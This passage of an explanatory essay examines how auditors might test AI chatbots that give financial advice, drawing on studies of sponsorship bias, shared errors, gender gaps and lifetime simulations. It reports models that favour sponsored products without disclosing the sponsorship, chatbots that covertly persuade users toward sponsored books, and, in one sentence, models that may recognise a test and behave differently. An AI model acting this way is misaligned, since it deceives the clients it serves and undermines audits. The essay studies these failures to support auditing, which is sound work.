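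The models recommended the sponsored flight to wealthy-sounding customers 64 percent of the time and to poorer-sounding ones 49 percent of the time, so an audit that used only poor clients would underestimate the bias. Wu and colleagues also told the models whether the site would earn a commission of 1, 10 or 20 percent, but the size of the commission had no consistent effect on the recommendations. A sponsored adviser may therefore promote a product that pays 1 percent as strongly as one that pays 20, and an auditor cannot rule out favouritism just because the advice does not vary with the size of the payment.

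Checking the replies for false statements would not help either. When customers asked to book an unsponsored flight and the models brought up a sponsored alternative, the researchers found no false claims about prices, travel times or stops. But the models did not disclose the sponsorship in 65 percent of cases on average. Of the five models from the original study, Claude 4.5 Opus had the lowest rates in the table, yet it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95 percent of the time. A single score for how well a model handles conflicts of interest would hide this contrast.

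Instructing the models to serve the customer lowered the rate of sponsored recommendations for many of them, but the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini were often above 90 percent even when they were told to consider only the customer's interests. Nora therefore can't be sure that asking the chatbot to act in her interest will remove a sponsor's influence.

A more concrete request worked much better. Maier and colleagues had the customer ask for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47 to 1 percent on average for the ten open models, and from 53 to 0 percent for the two from OpenAI. Clients can make the same request, and auditors can use it as a simple test that needs no access to the hidden instructions. They can ask the same question with and without requesting the table, and treat a change in the recommendation as a reason to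 investigate. The request will help less where the only product on offer is a bad one, as with the payday loan, because there is nothing to compare it with.

The repetition also shows how an auditor could mistake a strongly biased model for an almost unbiased one. In both studies, another language model read the replies and judged whether they recommended the sponsored flight. In the first attempt by Maier and colleagues, one of these judges used up its output limit on reasoning before it gave a verdict. The program recorded every such case as unclear, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent, when the original study implied about 65.

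### Would the client notice?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people can spot a sponsored recommendation for themselves. In the study, 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. A randomly selected fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time.

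| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 41% | 10% |

Listing the sponsored books first had little effect. Persuasion had a large effect, and the warning and labels did not reduce it by a statistically significant amount. All five models steered people, but they did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded, so comparing them would have shown very little.

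The last row is the worst case for a client, but an auditor would easily detect it. In 100 conversations, chance would produce about 20 sponsored choices, give or take 8, so 41 would stand out. The client has only her own conversation, where a recommendation for a sponsored book looks like any other.

But an auditor can count sponsored choices only if they know which books are sponsored. Salvi and colleagues knew because they drew up the list. Outside the laboratory, a sponsor's name may be in a contract or hidden instruction that nobody else has read, so the auditor has to guess it from the products that one adviser names far more often than its rivals do. The adviser may favor those products for innocent reasons. People may also be more careful with their pensions than when choosing a book.

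### How chatbots earn money

Until recently, the provider of a general chatbot had little to gain from Nora's choice of fund, because it earned money mainly from subscriptions and from businesses that paid to use the model. Advertising has changed this for OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, the most popular general chatbot. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that ChatGPT's ad platform launched in February 2026 and has since passed 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

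OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at $1 billion a year at the end of August, alongside income from subscriptions, business customers and developers. By early December the rate was $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure may not last, because it projects a holiday shopping peak over a whole year, and the rate before the holidays was $2 billion.

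The system uses the conversation to choose ads. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes software that turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching ads, while a specially trained language model interprets the chat and suggests candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that advertisers then compete in an auction. If Nora asks how to invest $100,000, a broker could bid to show her an ad while she is deciding.

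OpenAI says that a separate system writes the replies. If so, the sponsorship experiments do not describe ChatGPT's ads, because in those experiments the same model received the instruction to favor a sponsor and gave the advice. The experiments are much closer to what a broker, bank or travel site could do if it built its own assistant on another company's model and wrote the hidden instructions itself.

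Running ads and replies on separate systems doesn't guarantee that ads have no influence on the replies. EconoTimes describes the separation as a way to keep delays in the ad service from holding up replies. A provider could still later train its model on the replies that earned the most from ads. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI does this, but an inspection of the hidden instructions wouldn't reveal it, because none of them would need to mention sponsors.

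Other arrangements would give a provider a more direct stake in financial advice. The provider could earn a referral fee whenever a client of its chatbot opens an account with a particular broker. If the client had linked her bank account, the chatbot could also have access to data on how much money she had to move, and when. With a referral fee, the provider would gain most from clients who switch, so an auditor should look for advice that overstates the value of switching.

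Unlike a secret contract, ads on the screen show the auditor who is paying. The auditor can record which brokers advertise beside questions like Nora's, and check whether the replies recommend those brokers more often once the ads start. Since OpenAI has introduced ads country by country, countries without them can replace the rivals in the earlier formula. If replies name a broker 10 percent of the time everywhere before the ads, and later 25 percent of the time where it advertises and 13 percent where it doesn't, the difference to explain is 15 minus 3, or 12 points.

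However, companies often advertise when they have something new to offer, and the new offering alone may lead a model that searches the web to mention them more. The best test would be to switch a broker's ads on and off at random, but only the provider or the advertiser can do that. Without such a test, an outsider can establish at most that an adviser recommends companies more often when they pay its provider. Finding out why would require the equivalent of Schwab's internal analyses, which for a chatbot would include the operator's instructions and the records of what the provider rewarded in training.

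## If all the advisers agree, is the advice neutral?

Comparing advisers can show where one differs from the others, but it can't reveal a judgment that they all share. Suppose Nora tells three advisers that she has $100,000 and owes $80,000, which leaves her with a net worth of $20,000. They recommend that she hold 60, 61 and 59 percent of the $100,000 in shares. At 60 percent, a 40 percent fall in share prices would cost her $24,000, more than her net worth. An adviser that took the debt into account might have recommended 30 percent.

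To see why an audit misses this, write each recommendation as

equity share = right share for Nora + shared error + adviser's own error.

If 30 percent is right for her, the shared error is 30 points and the advisers' own errors are 0, +1 and −1. An audit subtracts one recommendation from another. The right percentage and the shared error are the same for every adviser, so they cancel, and the second and third advisers differ by 2 points whether the shared error is 30 points or zero. Adding a hundred more advisers with the same shared error would not help the audit detect it.

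The auditor can still find out whether the advisers use the debt by sending them the same profile without it. If the three recommendations stay the same, none of the advisers used the debt. But the auditor first has to think of testing debt, and somebody has to decide how much it should affect the advice.

### One answer that outweighs the rest

*One Size Fits None* looks for this kind of neglect across many facts at once. Ross and Lo had four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano) advise 1,000 invented clients. The profiles included age, income, savings, debt, dependents, risk tolerance, investment experience and time horizon. Ross and Lo used Latin hypercube sampling to spread the clients over the whole range of each fact and, as in the Bond University test, keep the facts nearly unrelated to one another. Each model divided each client's money among products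 from a list of 20, which ranged from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, and explained its decision.

The researchers then fitted a simpler statistical model to each language model's answers. The simpler model used the client's facts to predict how much money would go into each type of investment, and showed how much each fact contributed to the prediction. For GPT-4o, it explained 88 percent of the variation in the equity share, so it approximated GPT-4o's answers well.

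To measure how far the advice depended on only a few facts, the researchers turned the contributions into weights that add up to 1, then squared the weights and added them:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ².

Here s₁ is the weight of the first fact and k is the number of facts. If four facts have equal weight, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one fact has a weight of 0.88 and the other three have 0.04 each, the index is 0.78. GPT-4o's index for equities was 0.78 because the client's stated risk tolerance had a weight of 0.88.

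| Model | Weight of risk tolerance in the equity share | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% |

(The paper's text gives a range of 57 to 88 percent, slightly narrower than its detailed figures.) Risk tolerance also had the most weight in every model's decisions about bonds. Debt did not have the most weight for any type of investment in any model, although the clients' debts ranged from nothing to about $2 million. In GPT-4o's decisions about equities, risk tolerance had 88 percent of the weight, so debt had at most 12 percent. Debt could have had more in GPT-5.4's, where risk tolerance left 45 percent for everything else.

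The test had a similar gap. Its list of 20 products did not include paying off a loan, so a model that considered this the best use of Nora's money could not recommend it.

Ross and Lo repeated the test with web search, requiring the models to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions first. With search, all four models spread the money over more products. Search also made some decisions depend less on risk tolerance, whose weight in GPT-4o's decisions about cash fell from 82 to 42 percent. The effect on decisions about equities is unclear. The paper's text reports that GPT-4o's concentration index rose by 16 percent, but with a top weight of 81 percent the index can be at most 0.81² + 0.19² = 0.69, which is lower than without search.

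With the three GPT-5.4 models, search also made different clients' portfolios more alike. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the average similarity between portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The researchers think search steered the models toward a common set of current products. If search returns the same pages to every provider's model, an audit could find more agreement between providers even though none had become better at advising the particular client.

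Rounding can have the same effect. Without web search, 89 to 100 percent of the models' allocations were multiples of 5. Two advisers that would otherwise recommend 58 and 62 may both recommend 60 and appear to agree exactly.

### Whether other providers' models do the same

All four models came from OpenAI, so the study can't show whether the habit is common to the industry. The best evidence on this is *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, which tested 32 models and, according to Ross and Lo, found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance across the set. GPT, Gemini and Claude also relied heavily on risk tolerance in the Bond University test, but its client profiles did not mention debts. Even if all three models agreed about a client, the test could not show whether they would have ignored her debts.

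*One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, comes closer to Nora's problem. It gave leading models the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, each in its own language. The advice was nearly the same for every country, even though the models' explanations referred to local conditions. The models also failed to use the household's assets and debts, even when the prompt stated them. The advice did differ between models, so models can disagree about how much to put in shares and still leave out the same information.

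Fieberg, Hornuf and their co-authors, who ran the test of 32 models, consider the reliance on risk tolerance broadly appropriate, given modern portfolio theory. The textbook formula for the equity share partly supports this view, because it includes the client's risk aversion but not her age or income.

But the formula needs the client's real attitude to risk, which one answer on a questionnaire measures poorly. The formula also applies to all her finances, including her debts and future earnings. Ross and Lo add a legal argument that suitability rules require an adviser to consider both willingness and capacity to take risk. Advice based almost entirely on Nora's willingness doesn't meet that requirement, whatever percentage it recommends. I find this persuasive for GPT-4o but less so for GPT-5.4, which gave other facts nearly half the weight.

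### A shared taste for American companies

Another way to find a judgment that all the advisers share is to compare them with an outside benchmark. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann did this in *Biased echoes* (2025) with ChatGPT 3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Their invented investors had $10,000, were 15, 30 or 50 years old, and were willing to take little, some or a lot of risk. The researchers asked each model for a portfolio ten times for each combination of age and risk tolerance, making 270 requests in all. They compared the portfolios with a Vanguard fund that holds shares from all over the world, roughly in proportion to each company's market value.

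Winder and colleagues measured five risks: putting too much money in one country, putting too much in one industry, chasing recent winners, choosing investments whose managers try to beat the market, and paying high fees. The models' portfolios carried more of all five than the benchmark did. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Be careful! Financial advice from AI comes with risks* (2025), about 93 percent of the recommended equities were American, compared with 59 percent in the world fund. The models also favored technology and consumer companies.

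If the auditor had compared the three models only with each other, a shared preference for American shares would have looked like a consensus. Models from rival companies also share a preference for Apple and Microsoft, which would look like a consensus in the same kind of comparison. Zhi and colleagues warn that this preference could concentrate capital in a few dominant firms if enough people follow the advice.

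The world fund is an imperfect standard, though. The prompts were in English and gave the amount in dollars, so a model could reasonably have treated the client as American, and someone who will spend dollars in retirement has some reason to invest more at home. That would not fully justify the 93 percent, which leaves very little for the rest of the world, but it makes the gap of 34 percentage points harder to interpret. The result on fees is more solid, because if two funds hold the same shares, the cheaper one is better for every client, whatever their attitude to risk.

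All three models are now several generations old. *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, 2023), an early study of a slightly better model, found that GPT-4's portfolios reflected the client's risk tolerance but were weighted toward domestic companies and hardly changed with the client's time horizon.

Prompts meant to correct the biases helped only partly in the tests by Winder and colleagues. In *Making GenAI Smarter*, Hornuf, Streich and Töllich (2025) gave seven models extra material before asking them for a portfolio. General finance theory did not change the recommendations, perhaps because the models had already learned it, whether or not they applied it. Information about particular companies did change them. The new portfolios would have earned more in the past, but by taking more market risk, and the added risk fell mainly on risk-averse clients. An auditor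 who compared only past returns would have counted the change as an improvement.

### The 4 percent rule

At least five of the seven free chatbots in the household finance test advised a retired 67-year-old to withdraw 4 percent of her savings a year. In the usual form of this rule, a retiree withdraws 4 percent in the first year and then raises the dollar amount with inflation, so that the money lasts about 30 years.

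The rule sounds like a fact about markets, and it does depend on what investments earn. But it also assumes how long the client will live, how much she wants to leave to her heirs and when she wants to spend. To see how much these matter, suppose her savings earn a steady return r after inflation, she withdraws the same amount at the end of each year for N years, and she wants a fraction b of her savings to be left at the end. Then

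withdrawal rate = r × (1 − b / (1 + r)ᴺ) / (1 − 1 / (1 + r)ᴺ).

With savings of $500,000 and a return of 2 percent a year after inflation, the client could withdraw:

| What the client plans for | Rate in the first year | Amount in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years, nothing left | 4.5% | $22,300 |
| 20 years, nothing left | 6.1% | $30,600 |
| 30 years, half the savings left | 3.2% | $16,200 |
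| 30 years, nothing left, spending falls by 1% a year | 5.1% | $25,400 |

The last row uses a variant of the formula for someone who wants to travel while she is healthy. Every row uses the same return, so disagreement about markets doesn't explain why the amounts range from $16,200 to $30,600. The 4 percent rule gives all of these clients $20,000.

Because real returns are uncertain, it makes sense to withdraw less than the first row allows, but how much less is partly a value judgment. Thirty years takes a 67-year-old to 97, and most people don't live that long. An adviser who plans for thirty years treats running out of money at 92 as much worse than dying at 82 with money she would have liked to spend. Many retirees would agree, but one who is seriously ill and has no children might not. Someone who wants to buy a grandchild a flat might also disagree. If every chatbot recommends 4 percent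 to both of them, the audit records no disagreement, even though the number suits neither.

### When agreement is good evidence

Advisers may also agree because they are right. If ten doctors tell a patient to stop smoking, she has no reason to ask an eleventh. Vereckey reports that language models encourage people to save more, diversify their investments and take less risk as they age. Some of this advice has very strong support. For example, spreading money over many companies reduces the damage if one of them fails. A model that advised Nora to put everything into one company would increase the disagreement between advisers without offering anything useful.

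How much agreement proves depends on whether the advisers reached their answers separately. Suppose each of three advisers has a 70 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If they work independently and all give the same answer, the chance that it is right is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93.

If all three learned the answer from the same book, the second and third add nothing, and the chance is still 70 percent. Language models are probably somewhere in between, since different companies train them on much of the same public text.

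In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this dependence. They had seven models from four companies trade a share in 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between its price and its fair value, its recent trend, its volatility and analysts' views. Any competent trader buys what is cheap, so they first removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained, then checked whether the remaining trading was also similar across models.

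More capable models were more similar to each other. Across the 21 possible pairs, a pair's average score on a general test of ability, together with whether the same company had made both models, accounted for 48 or 58 percent of the variation in similarity, depending on the test. Ability was a strong predictor, but a shared provider made no significant difference. This suggests that an auditor who chooses advisers from different companies won't necessarily get independent opinions.

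The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each of the seven models appears in six of them. Weak models may also behave more erratically, which would make them less similar to other models. Part of the rise in similarity could therefore come from better models making fewer random mistakes, which isn't a bad thing.

The same study shows how little extra opinions help when advisers resemble each other. If σ² is the variance of one model's leftover behavior and ρ is the average correlation between models, the variance of the average of N models is

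(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

Only the first part shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and ρσ² at 0.010. Averaging three models gives a variance of 0.014, and averaging a hundred gives 0.010, about half that of a single model. If the hundred were independent, the figure would be 0.0002. Nobody has measured this for client advice, but if the numbers were similar, Nora could ask every chatbot on the market and still be left with about half the variance she was trying to average away.

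The researchers also simulated a market to see when similar behavior does harm. With accurate information, replacing random traders with language models kept the price closer to the share's fair value. They then gave every model the same false commentary, which said the stated fair value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the models to trade on a lower figure. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The commentary amounted to an instruction, so the result partly shows that models follow instructions. Each simulated market also used many copies of one model, so it resembles many clients consulting the same chatbot more than several providers agreeing.

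More capable models don't converge on everything. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, found that leading models fall into two groups. One includes the reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Neither group chose much like people do, and the reasoning models differed from people more. An auditor who tested only reasoning models could therefore find that they agree closely, even though the other group and most clients would choose differently.

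### Standards from outside

An auditor who suspects that automated advisers share an error needs a standard that doesn't come from them. Hornuf and colleagues used human advisers as a benchmark, and the models' portfolios did worse until the models received information about companies. But human advisers are a poor standard for finding shared errors, because they can share mistaken beliefs too, as the Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves did. The SAFE paper found that models follow retail financial advice more than academic finance. If the models have picked up human advisers' habits, comparing the two won't reveal those habits.

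Arithmetic can settle some cases. If Nora's credit card charges 20 percent interest, paying off a dollar of the debt saves her 20 cents a year for certain. If shares are expected to earn 7 percent and might lose money, nobody who prefers more money to less would buy them before paying off the card, and advisers who all recommended shares first would all be wrong. If her debt is a mortgage at 3 percent, arithmetic doesn't settle the choice, because shares will probably earn more and Nora has to decide whether the difference is worth the risk.

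Economists can also compare advice with a theory of rational planning over a lifetime, as Choukhmane and colleagues did, but Choukhmane told Vereckey that there are no clear benchmarks for this kind of advice. The law is even less precise, since it can require an adviser to consider Nora's debts without specifying how much those debts should reduce her equity share.

None of these standards can determine how much she should leave to her children, because only she can decide that. An auditor can at most check whether the advisers take her decision into account. The auditor could send them two retired clients who are identical except that one wants to leave half her savings to her family and the other wants to leave nothing. With the returns and the 30 years assumed above, the first could withdraw $16,200 in the first year and the second $22,300. If every adviser recommends $20,000 to both,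 they have all ignored how much each client wants to leave.

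## What do tests with invented clients leave out?

An auditor who invents a client also writes the client's message, and usually includes everything an adviser could want to know. The Bond University prompt gave the same nine facts about every client. Nandi and colleagues used the records of real households but wrote the prompts themselves. Choukhmane and colleagues instead asked 1,000 American adults to write to a chatbot in their own words.

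### What people tell a chatbot

Each person wrote one message about their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. The researchers dropped 33 people who failed a check for AI-written answers and 15 whose messages missed the topic, leaving 952 people. The financial descriptions averaged 43 words. About two thirds contained a number, and one third a dollar amount. One 25-year-old gave an income, a rent and a sum in savings, then asked where to put money "now that interest rates are going down", without saying what the money was for or when they would need it.

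Stated risk tolerance strongly influenced the advice in the tests with invented clients. But only 40 percent of the messages about investing mentioned risk, by a keyword count. When people don't mention risk, an adviser has to ask about it or use its default, so advisers could disagree more about these people than about clients with complete profiles.

Advice also varies more by chance with ordinary messages than with complete profiles. When the researchers put one person's messages through the whole process five times, the recommended equity share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If the answers follow a bell curve, two of them would differ by about 7 points on average, compared with at most 4.2 for the models Nandi's team tested. Some of this variation came from turning the written advice into numbers, but that step alone had a standard deviation of only 1.6 points. The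 comparison is rough because the models differ too, but an auditor who measures chance only on complete profiles will probably underestimate it, and should repeat some real messages as well.

### A lifetime of advice

To see the long-term effects of the advice, Choukhmane and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who start at 22 with no savings. For each year of a person's life, the simulation picks a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, puts the simulated person's figures into that respondent's messages and sends them to GPT-5.2. A second model turns the reply into dollar amounts. The simulation then draws a year of wages, job changes and investment returns, and the process repeats until the person dies, no later than age 89.

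The researchers judged the results by life-cycle theory, the branch of economics that works out how to spread spending and risk over a whole life. It recommends saving in good years to keep spending steady in bad years and in retirement. It also recommends holding a broad mix of shares and reducing them later in life, because a young worker's future wages act as a reserve that an older worker has mostly used up. In its simplest form, with wages as safe as bonds, the rule is

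equity share of savings = target share × (savings + value of future wages) / savings.

Suppose Nora wants 30 percent of everything she has, including her future wages, in shares. At 45, she has $100,000 in savings and future wages worth perhaps $1.2 million. Thirty percent of the total is $390,000, which is more than her savings, so she would put all her savings in shares. At 64, with $600,000 in savings and $90,000 in wages to come, she would put $207,000 in shares, or about 35 percent of her savings. If her job is insecure, the case for holding so many shares at 45 is weaker.

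By this standard, the advice would help most people. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000. Nearly everyone who followed the advice would own shares, and almost all would have more than $10,000 by age 30.

The simulation also exposed a weakness that most tests with invented clients can't detect. When share prices rise, shares make up more of a portfolio, and an investor who wants to keep the same level of risk has to sell some. GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings and let their existing portfolios drift. A more detailed prompt did not fix this. The Bond University clients had $200,000 to invest and no existing portfolio to adjust, so the test could make an adviser look better than it is. Giving some clients an unbalanced portfolio would make this weakness detectable.

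Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra produced similar lifetime patterns, but similar averages can hide disagreement about individuals, as they did in the Bond University test. Sending the same 952 sets of messages to several providers and comparing the replies person by person would show how often real clients get conflicting advice.

### Who ends up with less

The researchers then reran the simulation with messages from one group at a time, keeping wages, job losses and returns the same. These are the differences for people who follow the advice:

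| Whose messages | Wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | Equity share 2.9 points lower |
| People who missed a question on a financial literacy test, compared with those who got all five right | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | Equity share 1.6 points lower |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Lower savings |

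In the March 2026 version of the paper, the gaps were 4 to 5 percent at retirement. Stocks in the simulation earn 6.4 percentage points a year more than the safe investment, so a difference of only 2.9 points in the equity share costs about 0.19 percent of savings a year before tax, or nearly 4 percent on money invested for 20 years.

Tests with standard profiles miss such gaps because a single author writes all the prompts. The simulation may also understate how far apart individuals end up, because it draws messages from a new respondent every year. Someone who would ask about cryptocurrency all their life gets a mixture of other people's questions instead.

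To find out how much of the gender difference came from the messages, the researchers took the 83 percent that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

change in equity share = a × (a woman wrote the message) + b × (the label says "woman") + group average,

where the group consists of people of similar age, income and employment status. The estimates were −0.96 points for a and −0.54 for b. Women's messages therefore accounted for 64 percent of the combined 1.50 points, and the label for 36 percent. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the label's part could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

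The split applies only to the advice in a single year. The experiment therefore doesn't support Vereckey's use of the same split to divide the wealth gap and attribute $17,000 of it to the label.

Men wrote more about stocks and strategy, while women wrote more about debt and safe accounts. A woman who asks for safety should get safer advice. But if she mentions groceries only because she has just paid for them, the model may treat her as more cautious than she is.

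### Bias or longer lives?

The label's effect is harder to judge because the messages were otherwise the same. It could come from a stereotype or from a reasonable guess about how long the client will live, and *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that the researchers find it hard to tell which.

Women's longer lives are a weak justification for recommending that they hold fewer shares, because a longer retirement can also be a reason to take more risk. *Asset Allocation of Two-Person Households under Different Longevity Expectations* makes this argument, and found riskier portfolios among couples nearing retirement when the spouse who made the decisions expected to live longer. The economist David Babbel reached the opposite conclusion, according to InvestmentNews's *Study: Women should lighten equity load* (2008). He recommended that women hold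 fewer shares and put 40 to 80 percent of their retirement assets into annuities, which pay an income for life, so a chatbot that recommends fewer shares without suggesting an annuity follows only half of his advice.

*Ambiguity Aversion, Portfolio Choice, and Life Expectancy* (Macaulay and Shi, 2025) reports that, in American survey data, young people who expected to live longer held less risky portfolios, while older people who expected to live longer held riskier ones. In the simulation, women got fewer shares at every age, which fits the survey pattern poorly, although most of the gap came from what women wrote.

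Income is a better justification. *The Gender Investment Gap over the Life-Cycle* (Bacher, 2023) shows that single women can sensibly hold fewer shares than single men with the same attitude to risk, because on average they expect to earn less and to have more children living with them. But a chatbot can ask about pay and children, and a well-paid woman without children gains nothing from advice based on the average.

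The simulation can't show whether women should hold fewer shares than men, because it gives both the same wages and life expectancy. If real women's circumstances do call for fewer shares, the $60,000 estimate of the harm is too high.

In *The Worth of a "Wo"*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) tested 33 models from five providers and found that changing only "man" to "woman" lowered the recommended share in equity funds by 1.8 percentage points. More information about the client shrank the gap but did not remove it. This result fits a model that uses gender to fill in missing facts, but it also fits one that relies less on a stereotype when given more information. The best test would state the client's life expectancy, job security and number of children, and check whether the client's gender still changes the advice.

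Some differences are hard to defend by pointing to a client's longer life or less secure income. One pair of replies in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) advises a man to keep six months of expenses for emergencies and a woman to keep at least three, although either of those would be a reason for her to keep more.

Choukhmane and colleagues found that adding a label for race had almost no effect on the advice. They caution that providers train their models to handle statements like "I am Black" carefully, so a name or dialect might still change the advice, as names may have done with Gemini in the Bond University test.

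### Debt and clients who should not invest yet

"Debt" was one of the most common words in the respondents' messages, but advisers in the Bond University test could only recommend one of three portfolios. Suppose one adviser would tell Nora to pay off her credit card before investing, and another would tell her to invest now. If both have to choose a portfolio, they may choose the same one, and the auditor will record that they agree.

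Letting the adviser answer freely helps only if the scoring has a category for the answer. In the simulation, debt payments counted as spending, so paying $5,000 off a credit card looked the same as spending $5,000 on a holiday. If a reply named no amount to spend or save, the scoring treated it as advice to spend the year's whole income. Both rules make the advice look less thrifty than it is. An auditor should record "pay off the loan" and "don't invest yet" as separate answers, and count the interest that a debt payment saves.

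The scoring can also hide disagreement about how much to hold in shares. Target-date funds move from shares to bonds as retirement approaches, and different companies do this at different speeds. Unless the reply stated a split, the simulation assumed that every target-date fund held the same percentage in shares at a given age, for example 80 percent at 45. Two advisers that chose funds with very different holdings would therefore appear to agree. Looking up what each fund holds would fix this.

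### Facts the client leaves out

A human adviser can ask Nora about her debts before recommending anything, but most tests send a chatbot one message and score its first reply. They therefore underrate a chatbot that would have asked a good question next. When the message gives a complete profile, they also overrate a chatbot that would never have asked for those details.

Two researchers at the University of Canberra tested ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity with clients in vulnerable situations. They describe three of these clients in Stuff's *Ever used or thought of using artificial intelligence (AI) for financial advice?* One was a single parent of two with a modest income, whose cousin had recommended cryptocurrency. The chatbots advised caution, but ChatGPT still explained in detail how to start and suggested cryptocurrencies for beginners. The researchers argue that a good human adviser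 would first have found out about the parent's overall finances, time horizon and appetite for risk. The study didn't test this, because it compared only chatbots.

The second client, a pregnant woman planning her maternity leave, said in her prompt that her partner did not share money with her. ChatGPT and Perplexity still assumed that the partner would help with household costs, so asking her more questions would not have helped. The third client, a 22-year-old graduate, wanted to save for a home during a cost-of-living crisis, and the recommendations did not account for how much harder high prices would make it. The study, *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026), found little explicit bias but concluded that the chatbots took too little account of the clients' vulnerability.

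An auditor can test for both failures with a simulated client who reveals certain facts only when asked. The auditor counts how many of those facts the adviser collects and checks whether the recommendation uses them. Some simulated clients should be reluctant to talk, because fear of being judged can stop people from admitting a mistake, according to research described in MIT IDE's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*.

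Some invented clients should get something wrong. The British consumer organization Which? asked chatbots how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the mistake. A test with only accurate profiles would not have revealed this failure and would have made both look more reliable.

### When an adviser declines

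An adviser may also refuse to recommend a portfolio, as Gemini did in the household finance test. An auditor who drops refusals from the data can make a careful adviser look reckless. Suppose two advisers see the same 100 clients and both recommend 60 percent in shares for 70 of them. The other 30 have heavy debts. The first adviser refuses to recommend a portfolio for them and sends them to a debt counselor, while the second recommends 30 percent in shares. If the auditor drops the refusals, the first adviser's average is 60 percent and the second's is 51, so the first appears to take more risk even though it recommended no shares to the indebted clients.

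The auditor should report how often each adviser refuses clients and which ones, then compare portfolios only for clients whom both advised. This would show that the two advisers agree completely on the 70 clients they both advised and disagree on whether the other 30 should invest at all.

### The app and the next version

Researchers often send their prompts through a programming interface, which connects their software directly to the model, but clients mostly use an app, which may search the web, remember earlier conversations or see a linked bank account. If the app remembers that a client is a woman, her gender could affect its advice even when she doesn't mention it, so a test without memory may understate how much advice differs between clients. It may also understate the quality of the advice, because the app might remember a mortgage that she forgot to mention.

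Which? avoided part of this problem by testing the free versions of five AI tools that consumers use. The Canberra researchers also used the public chatbots, but in private browser windows with the history cleared. That made the runs easier to compare, but it removed the history a chatbot would have with a regular user. An auditor could measure how memory changes the advice by sending the same question through the programming interface, a new account and several accounts with different histories. Linked bank accounts are harder to test because the auditor needs accounts with realistic balances and transactions.

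Even a realistic test goes out of date when the provider replaces the model. GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's latest model when Choukhmane's team ran its main analysis, but by July 2026 the team had added GPT-5.6 Terra. The newer model's advice implied the same risk aversion, and Foltyn and Olsson found the gender gap in both older and newer models, so broad patterns can persist across versions. Narrower findings, such as Claude recommending more risk to education savers, may not. Clients who rely on an old audit could then guard against a problem that no longer exists or miss a new one. Auditors should date their results, keep the replies and rerun the same prompts after each release. They should also include messages written by ordinary people, because models may detect a test and respond differently than they would to a real client.

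### What clients do with the advice

A survey of 4,000 people by the data company J.D. Power found that 40 percent had used AI to help manage their money in the previous three months, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026). More than a third of those users said the advice helped them make better decisions. People can find advice helpful without following it, but the simulated people followed it exactly, every year, for their whole lives.

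If real clients ignore much of the advice, the simulation overstates both the benefits of the advice and the gaps between groups. Following only part of the advice could also do harm. Suppose Nora puts $80,000 of her $100,000 in shares on an adviser's recommendation and the rest in bonds. Share prices fall by 40 percent and her bonds hold their value, leaving her with $68,000. She panics and sells her shares, so she still has $68,000 when prices recover. With $40,000 in shares, her total would have fallen to $84,000, and it would have returned to $100,000 if the smaller loss had not frightened her into selling. An audit that compared only the expected returns of the two portfolios would have ranked the one with $80,000 in shares higher.

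Choukhmane and colleagues cite early evidence that clients of an AI-powered investment adviser acted on its recommendations, but that those who intervened more earned less for the risk they took. Intervening may not have caused the worse results, since anxious or overconfident investors may intervene more and also choose badly in other ways. A stronger test would assign willing clients to different advisers at random and follow their accounts for several years, including at least one sharp fall in the market.

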